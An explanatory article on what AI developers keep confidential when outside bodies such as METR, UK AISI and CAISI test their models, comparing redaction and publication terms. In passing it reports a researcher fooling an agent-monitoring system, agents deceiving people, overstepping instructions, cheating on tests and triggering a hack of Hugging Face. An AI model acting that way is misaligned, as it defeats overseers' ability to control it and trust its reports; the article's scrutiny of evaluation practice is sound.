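# Confidential and anonymous participation by AI developers in shared safety-testing bodies

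## What can a developer keep secret when it joins a shared safety-testing body?

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, increasingly let outside organisations test their models and examine their risk management. A shared safety-testing body is an organisation that does this for several developers or pools their findings. Developers mostly take part by agreement, so they have room to negotiate what others learn.

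Participation is confidential when the body knows who the developer is but keeps some fact about its involvement from others. It is anonymous when results or reports appear without the developer's name, so that readers cannot tell whose they are. A developer can have either one without the other, but people tend to use the two words interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion.

### Who does the testing, and what they need

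METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

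The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It depends on companies agreeing to give it access to their models, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

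The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, is relevant here more for pooling findings than for running tests. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to break in and tamper with a model; and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

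UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a safety evaluation as an assessment of what an AI system can do. Testers may run automated sets of questions, ask experts to attack the safeguards ("red-teaming"), compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine, or see how far the model gets as an agent with tools. A customer's access may be enough to test a model already on sale, but testing an unreleased model requires access that customers don't have. For the work described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how those companies use their models internally. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its agents, and succeeded with modest effort.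 An evaluator with that sort of access learns information that would be valuable to the developer's competitors.

### Five things to hide

Most basically, a developer can keep its participation secret. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies had been in talks about a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Although there was no body yet to join, outsiders could not have known which companies were involved in the talks until someone disclosed it.

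A developer may instead hide which results are its own. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported tests on five language models from major labs, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and two could complete short software tasks as agents. Trade press coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, could identify the models only by colour. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* described the models as publicly available, so some of the developers may have had little or no role in the testing.

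A developer can also keep the evidence behind a finding secret. METR (2026) reviewed a section of a risk report in which Anthropic assessed the danger of AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company's name and the unfavourable verdict were public. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case rested substantially on material that outsiders could not inspect, including internal test suites and a survey of staff on how they used the model. Anthropic's report summarised the survey results. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

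A developer can also keep a refusal or withdrawal secret. If access depends on consent, some developers will presumably refuse, and others will agree but later withdraw. A silent exit is an invited developer's right to leave an assessment without the body disclosing that the developer ever took part. Where developers have this right, outsiders cannot count the exits or tell from a list of participants whether a missing company was never invited, declined, or withdrew after reading the draft.

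Finally, members can keep the terms of the agreement secret, including who may publish what, who can demand changes, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The Frontier Model Forum's page on its 2025 agreement describes the categories of information but does not reproduce the text. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, noted that the full agreement was not public, so it was impossible to say how it would be enforced, "if at all". One comment is weak evidence about the Forum, but it illustrates that people who cannot read the terms cannot tell whether members are bound to share information or only intend to.

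### Four audiences

What a developer can keep secret depends on the audience, and the public is often the last to hear. For two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet also lists national security partners and international counterparts among those who benefit from the findings. A developer in that position keeps little or nothing secret from the British state, but a great deal from its customers.

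In an industry group, the order is nearly reversed. Rival companies see the material first, and governments see it if a developer chooses to show them. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes briefings to governments as voluntary and possibly informal, "shaped by mutual agreement". The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information confidentially, while pilots with companies outside the Forum and further channels to governments were still being planned.

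A developer could reasonably give its own government details of a training run that it withholds entirely from a foreign one. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) distinguishes what a developer might tell everyone from what it might tell only trusted actors "such as home governments". The details that might be shared include the dates of the run, the computing power it will use, a description of the data and the capability the developer expects.

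A developer can keep some information secret from most of the testing body's own staff. METR, for example, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and only they can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows what it is. These rules are meant to prevent leaks and seem sensible for that purpose, but they also mean that most colleagues can't notice if something goes wrong with a project.

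In the table below, entries that name an organisation come from the cases above, and the others are illustrations. A dash marks a combination of little importance.

| What is hidden | From the public | From rival members | From governments | From the body's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the developer takes part | Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, until September 2026 | Members know how many firms have joined, but not which | An industry group does not pass on its list of participants | METR staff outside a project hear only a codename |
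| Which results are its own | UK AISI reports on "Red" and "Purple" | Each firm sees its own score beside unlabelled ones | A ministry receives only pooled figures | Graders mark answers without knowing whose model wrote them |
| The evidence behind the findings | Anthropic's internal test suites, in the report that METR reviewed | A firm warns of a jailbreak and withholds the exact prompt | An agency gets a summary and no transcripts | Only the assigned METR researchers can read a model's outputs |
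| A refusal or withdrawal | A silent exit | Remaining members do not learn why a seat is empty | An agency hears only of completed assessments | – |
| The terms of the agreement | The Frontier Model Forum's full 2025 agreement | One member has a side letter with better terms | – | Researchers work within limits set by a contract they have not read |

Some of the secrets in these cells are harmless or even useful. For example, graders who do not know whose model they are marking have less opportunity to favour anyone. Whether a body's secrecy is grounds for complaint therefore depends on which cell the secret belongs in.

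### Trade secrets are something else

Almost every company that opens its systems to an outsider asks to keep its trade secrets, and that request alone does not make its participation confidential in a way that should cause concern. A rough way to tell trade secrets from facts about participation is to ask whether the hidden fact would exist if the developer had never joined. A training recipe or the design of an unreleased product would exist anyway. The developer's test scores, its decision to quit halfway and its right to edit the report exist only because it joined. When a body withholds facts of this second kind, its readers lose information that the arrangement produced.

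The rule is harder to apply to evidence. Anthropic's staff survey would presumably have existed without METR, so by this rule it is an ordinary company secret. But it was also part of the support for a safety claim that Anthropic had made publicly. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so that readers would know where they couldn't check the evidence themselves.

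Two other kinds of secrecy serve the testing body and the public more than the developer. UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, such as a developer training a model on the questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also omits details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of nine countries and the European Union agreed that transparent, repeatable evaluations give people confidence in the results, but left open what information to share.

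### Named but hidden, unnamed but exposed

Suppose a hypothetical company, Corvane, is one of six developers in a testing scheme. Its safeguards are so weak that an expert gets past them in twenty minutes.

In one scenario, Corvane announces its membership and puts the body's logo on its website. The body publishes a single report on all six developers, which says that its testers broke the safeguards of every model in a median time of nine hours. The report gives no figures for individual companies, and the contract forbids staff to discuss them. The public knows that Corvane is a member but not how long its safeguards lasted. People may even be misled, because they could take the logo as an endorsement and the nine-hour median as Corvane's own result.

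In the other version, the body publishes a forty-page report on "Developer C" that never names Corvane. It includes the score on every test, the twenty minutes, an outline of the attack, the company's objections and the evaluator's opinion that the model was not ready for release. A researcher or a legislator would much prefer this report to the first one, but a hospital deciding whether to buy from Corvane can't use it, because it has no way to tell that Developer C is Corvane.

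Some people need to know which developers are taking part, while others need information about safety. UK AISI's disclosure of both has varied. In 2024 it used colours in place of model names, but by 2026 it was publishing an evaluation that named OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The problem of small numbers

The second version of the Corvane story has a weakness, which is that somebody will work out who Developer C is.

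Anonymity depends on having many people or companies who could be the source. When UK AISI surveyed 2,028 people about their use of AI for emotional support, no reader could identify a participant from the percentages. There are far fewer frontier developers. If an unnamed result could have come from any of five companies, a random guess is right one time in five, and almost every reader knows something that improves those odds.

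In a simple case, five anonymous models come from five known companies, one from each. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match companies to labels. A company that took part and recognises its own scores has only 24 left to consider. If a release date reveals one more match, 6 remain. Rivals that took part therefore have fewer possibilities to rule out than the public does, and they are often the audience the developer most wanted to keep this information from.

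Clues of this sort are hard to avoid in a useful report. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two unnamed leading systems and found that one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. It also disclosed that they were released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Anyone can list the few pairs of leading models that fit. If the models are commercially available, a determined reader can also run similar tests on the candidates and see which results match.

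An evaluator can also reveal confidential information by denying that it has access to a model. Suppose it is known to be testing an unreleased model, and a journalist asks about each of five companies in turn. If the evaluator truthfully says it has no access to four companies' models but answers "no comment" about the fifth, the journalist can infer whose model it is testing, even though the evaluator has broken no explicit promise. METR's confidentiality policy lists this as an easy mistake, because confirming that it lacks access to something "reveals information by exclusion". An evaluator can avoid this by giving the same non-answer every time, even when it has nothing to hide. METR's staff practise with mock questioning when they join. They are also told to avoid remarks such as that no lab has anything close to a given capability, since a statement about all the labs may disclose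 something about the one whose unreleased model they have seen.

A body can protect its participants better by publishing less. UK AISI mostly pooled its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and explained that it did not mean to compare particular models or developers. But readers then learn less, as in the first Corvane story. If a body instead publishes the detail and withholds only the name, people may suspect a company that had nothing to do with the bad result. That company's natural defence is to deny involvement, which narrows the list of suspects.

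## How have independent evaluators handled developers that want secrecy?

Early in 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together on how likely they were to lose control of the AI agents they use internally. It needed confidential information from the four competitors but also wanted to publish its findings. METR made several more secrecy agreements that year, which differ mainly in who decided what the public could read.

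### Four private reports and a public one

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had laid out the plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, repeat the assessments periodically, and combine them into a public assessment of the industry. Assessing whole companies makes the secrecy problem harder because the review has to cover models that may never be released and how staff use them, whereas a review of a model about to go on sale mostly concerns a product customers will soon have anyway.

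METR ran the pilot in February and March and published the results in May. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence could be published, according to METR's announcement of the results. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long. The companies had no right to approve it, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a secureainow newsletter post that presented the pilot as a model for what Congress should require.

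So a company couldn't block the report, but it could weaken parts of it by withholding evidence that METR couldn't get elsewhere. Suppose Corvane, the invented company from the previous section, had taken part, and its internal logs showed agents evading its monitoring. METR could still conclude that the monitoring was poor, even if Corvane objected. But if Corvane refused to make the logs public, METR would need other evidence to support the conclusion. It could cite its own tests if they had found the same weakness. If the logs were the only evidence, METR would have to state the conclusion without support, and might reasonably soften it or leave it out.

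METR had some protection against companies withholding evidence, because it gathered a lot of evidence itself. To judge what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents deceived people or overstepped their instructions. These came from public documents, private company reports, and cheating that METR saw in its own tests, so the collection would still have contained incidents if any one company had withheld its reports.

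METR could also publish statements that covered all the participants at once. For instance, it reported that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. This matters for safety because people can monitor written reasoning. The claim depends on design details that companies guard closely, but a single statement about all four reveals very little about any of them. This method only works when the same statement is true of every company. If three models had needed to write out their reasoning and the fourth had not, METR would have had to name the exception, say "most" and leave readers guessing, or omit the finding.

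METR's progress report and Neal & Leroy's account both name the four companies that took part in the pilot, but neither gives the terms on which a company could leave. If the agreements allowed a company to withdraw without public notice, a fifth could have joined, read its private report and left, and readers of these accounts would not know.

### Reading the unredacted version

Before this, METR had instead reviewed a report that the developer wrote about itself. Developers usually publish such reports with some information redacted. Readers can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds, but an evaluator who has seen the full version can.

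In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR asked for more evidence and received some of it in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. The published review has a section on Anthropic's argument and what it had removed from the public version. In March 2026, METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading it in full.

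This was a big improvement on METR's earliest work with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, was written to correct some people's assumption that METR had audited GPT-4 and the first Claude models. It described those projects as informal pilots or research collaborations that were all under non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight.

The public benefits from a review of this kind only if the evaluator can comment on the redactions. A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note on whether information was removed and whether it mattered to the conclusions. Readers of a good statement learn that someone who could see the removed evidence thinks the argument holds up without it. This is less useful than seeing the evidence, and how much less depends on how far readers trust the evaluator. But the developer gives up almost nothing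 by allowing the statement, since it needn't reveal any of the removed content.

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research shows a gap in this system. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR had received some of the non-public evidence behind the claims through other projects. A company that leaves evidence out of a document from the start has nothing to redact, so a redaction statement that covers only deletions will not reveal the omission.

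### How METR keeps rivals' secrets apart

An evaluator that works with four competitors also has to stop its own staff from carrying information between them. METR uses six confidentiality levels for this purpose, which it described publicly in February 2026 while the pilot was under way. The levels apply to models and also to METR's policy work, funding and relationships with laboratories, so the fact that it is working with a company can be secret, even within METR. Staff who need to mention the developer of an unreleased model use the model's codename, as in "playful-panda lab".

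Much of the policy concerns ordinary ways information can leak. The name of a meeting can appear on the screen outside a conference room, or voices can carry through a thin wall. An employee with inside knowledge who makes forecasts on a public prediction market could tip off others watching it. METR labels its documents and chat channels with their confidentiality level so that nobody has to remember it, makes a separate secret copy of its testing code for each evaluation, and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

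Developers have good reason to want these protections. METR's *Updates* disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models earlier in the year and had later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation that holds confidential material from several frontier developers is an obvious target, and a leak from it could hurt all of them.

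METR's staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information, because an offhand criticism could otherwise reveal the result of a private test. A METR researcher who sees something alarming inside a company can therefore tell the public only through METR's official publications. In practice, the company can keep from the public anything it can remove from those publications, unless somebody breaks the rules.

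### A 61-page report and a broad summary

METR accepted tighter terms at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents. They were trying out embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

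OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers finished.

Most of these terms are easy to defend. A detailed account of how to get past a monitoring system would help attackers, and the people who most need the details are the ones who have to fix the system. That justifies a long private report, a short public one and probably some right to redact, but not the last term. A sentence like "OpenAI removed two passages, neither of which affects our conclusions" wouldn't help an attacker. Without it, a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a harmless product name or the most serious finding.

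METR and Redwood did at least make the restriction public, so readers knew to be careful. Both organizations also said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Even a full right to disclose redactions would have had limited value, because the agreement to publish a summary had already kept most of the 61 pages from the public. A redaction statement would cover what OpenAI removed from the summary, but not necessarily what METR and Redwood left out when writing it.

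The same two nonprofits wrote another report on OpenAI that summer, about an incident in which agents running on its models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI again redacted non-public information. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this time METR and Redwood told readers they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

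They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting. A developer can therefore influence a report without requesting any deletions, because the evaluator is already thinking about whether the next developer will grant access.

Access was also a problem, and publication rights are of little use to an evaluator who never sees the relevant files. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data themselves and pointed them out.

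### The argument over editorial control

By September Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

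Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve full texts. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

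OpenAI's answer seems inconsistent with the terms of its own review in July and August, which did not let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions. Perhaps OpenAI has changed its practice since then, or considered that review an exception because it was a pilot. Either way, a general assurance about standard practice does not reliably show what terms a particular evaluator has signed.

The contracts can also be stricter than they sound. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and technology companies put similar clauses in most of their agreements. How much such a clause restricts an evaluator depends on what the contract counts as confidential. If that is only a short list of trade secrets, the evaluator can write freely about everything else, but if it includes anything the evaluator learns on the premises,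 the developer can veto the whole report.

The companies were worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Two of the precautions under discussion were having their employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the bar applied to individuals, METR would only need a larger staff, but if it applied to whole organisations, no organisation could embed evaluators at several developers at once and compare what they found.

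More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed its own principles. Reuters reported that under these principles, developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. The demand for private interviews conflicts with the idea of having employees watch. An engineer who doubts the company's safeguards will presumably say less with a colleague in the room.

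Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR is better placed than most to resist this pressure because it raised about $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August. But donors can't give it access to an unreleased model, and its experience with the Hugging Face report suggests that the pressure works on well-funded evaluators too.

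### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, the day after METR proposed its principles, Anthropic announced that it was sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The third tier, which included only METR, has similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

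Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and could require redactions only in narrowly defined categories.

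Press accounts named the same three categories of information (customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture) but differed on how they were restricted. Reuters described all three as off limits to METR's staff, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described them as grounds for removing material from a report. Both may be true, since METR might infer details of a model's architecture from data it was allowed to see, and Anthropic would then want to keep them out of print. The difference matters because only a redaction is visible in the report. If METR never saw the material, readers have to rely on METR to say so, which is presumably why its principles call for transparency about limits on access as well as redactions.

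Under these terms, METR could have written something like "Anthropic removed a passage about its model architecture, and we think readers needed it." Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute without seeing the passage, but a company that expects the press to report such an objection has a reason to redact less. At OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that there had been a redaction, let alone object to it.

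Evaluators in the first tier are in a much weaker position. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needed Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights. SecureBio therefore knew while writing that the company it was reviewing would decide whether to expand them, although it is reasonable for a developer to want some experience with an evaluator before trusting it with more.

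Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The physical set-up is similar, but Anthropic picks its evaluators and decides which tier they belong in, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisor or send the inspectors home. Compared with METR's principles, the terms look good on redactions but otherwise incomplete, since Reuters' account mentions neither a publication deadline nor a right to interview staff in private.

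### What Anthropic removed in November

METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. One reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in the company's August risk report, which METR had read in both a public and a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who read only the public version would have had difficulty discovering the understatement.

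The other assessment came from an investigation inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

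The generous terms on which METR had by then been embedded at Anthropic for weeks did not cover this report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories it announced on 15 October. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

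METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a METR statement quoted in thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, data on how efficient the company's methods had become, and the results of staff surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of METR's access, so the public version contains only a summary of it.

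METR dealt with this by publishing a table of important evidence that showed what it could and couldn't discuss. In its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted in German, METR said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the sensitive part. But it said that the table, or an explanation elsewhere in the text, accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly which kinds of evidence are missing, which is a lot more than readers of the OpenAI summary knew. METR still judged the result inadequate in one respect, because the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than it considered ideal for questions this important.

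It isn't obvious that others can rely so heavily on METR's judgement. METR said that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it all together. For example, METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Second and third opinions would be most useful on this sort of question, but outsiders didn't have the material to form them.

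Redactions can also mislead readers by leaving weak evidence in a report. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic did not redact the polls, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* included the figure of 12 in its key takeaways.

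Anthropic did let METR include benchmark results for three unreleased models and the months in which their training finished. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the names Anthropic had given it. It understood that Anthropic used other codenames internally but, despite its extensive access, wasn't told them. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. With the newer models included, METR's estimate was 1.9 times.

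### McCandlish's defence and its limits

McCandlish responded on the day the report came out, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a precise account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons and promised it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

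The argument about the roadmap is a serious one, because if METR's hidden evidence includes, say, which methods of automating research worked best, publishing it might well speed up other companies, which nobody worried about the pace of AI should want. But the commercial motive would lead Anthropic to redact the same passages. The company was also about to sell its shares to the public, in what could have been the largest offering ever, so it had strong financial reasons to protect both its trade secrets and its reputation. Readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction, or whether a neutral referee would have allowed some of the passages to be published. However, Anthropic did let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion a few weeks after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, which suggests it wasn't simply removing bad news.

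The defence is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, and from the public, because rivals can read anything that is published. It is a much weaker reason to keep it from a government body that can hold the full report in confidence. Thezvi was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report, but thought that Congress should want to see the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

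In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, had been looking into whether developers should have to submit their models to independent safety tests before release, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Its members questioned executives from all four companies on 13 October, about three weeks before METR's report came out. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that Lord Booth-Smith, appearing for Anthropic, described the company's safety processes as "rigorous".

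If a committee like this one asked for the full report, that would be a fair test of McCandlish's argument. MPs aren't going to train a frontier model, so the worry about a roadmap would apply only if the report leaked or the committee published it. Anthropic could reasonably ask for assurances against both, or offer to let members read the report in a closed room. If it refused even a closed-room reading, it would need a reason other than the one McCandlish gave.

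### The terms side by side

The table lists the arrangements from 2026 in order of when the work began or the terms were announced. A dash marks a term that the accounts above do not give.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could publish | What the developer could remove | What the evaluator could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | An industry-wide report that the companies had no right to approve | Their own non-public evidence | – |
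| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident, summer | A report with their findings | Non-public information | How the text had changed, and that nothing else important to the conclusions had gone |
| METR's investigation of acceleration at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Its overall conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, with a table of the evidence |
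| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio), announced 15 October | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, by withholding approval | – |
| Anthropic's second tier, announced 15 October | Its findings, without approval | Some information, by redaction | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR), announced 15 October | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Only narrowly defined categories | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether it agrees |

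## Do government institutes and industry groups say who takes part?

METR named the companies it assessed in 2026, and most of the arguments were about what it could publish about them. Government institutes and industry groups also name many of their partners, but often only in a press release when a company signs up. Later readers can't tell from the release whether the list was complete, whether any company has left since, or which models the body has tested.

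### UK AISI names some models and pools others

Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government got Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to promise its new institute access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. So the public knew early which companies had agreed to take part.

Knowing which four companies had made promises did little to identify the models in the colour-coded results of May 2024. The results used five colours, one for each model, so either one of the four companies had made more than one of the models or at least one model came from a company that had made no such promise.

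UK AISI has since named some models, such as GPT-5.5, and pooled its results for others. If no report names a model, UK AISI may never have tested it, the results may be part of a pooled figure, or only the developer and the government may have seen them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a developer had asked UK AISI not to publish a bad result or UK AISI hadn't yet tested the model.

The public also learns little about the terms. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 to govern testing. Microsoft's involvement was already public because it was one of the four companies that made the Bletchley promise. The article leaves out the terms that would have been news, namely what the agreement allowed UK AISI to publish and how Microsoft could leave.

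### More than 40 American evaluations

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

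That makes five named companies, which Tom's Hardware described as every major frontier lab in the United States. Meta isn't among them, although METR had just included it in its assessment of four leading developers. NIST didn't claim that its list was complete, so Meta could have had an unannounced agreement, but it is much more likely that it had none.

CAISI discloses less about the models it tests than about the companies that develop them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST named none of the models and gave no breakdown by company. CAISI could have tested every important model from all five companies, or it could have tested one company's models constantly and another's only once.

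Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part and send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The government can therefore share the findings widely among its agencies, and with the developer, without publishing them.

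The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A company can usually waive its own confidentiality, for instance to publicise a good result, but it can't declassify a government test.

NIST's announcement doesn't cover what happens when a company leaves. If one of the five let its agreement lapse, CAISI might not tell anyone, and the company's name would still be in the old press release.

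### The White House's unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that gave his administration 60 days to write a framework for vetting frontier models before release. The framework was supposed to define which models were eligible. Companies could submit those models up to 30 days before they went on sale, and the order said that this was not a licensing requirement.

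The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Only a select group of companies, which could choose whether to participate, would know the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. It isn't clear when the framework was finished, because company representatives met in Washington on 4 August to review what Forlini called the current draft.

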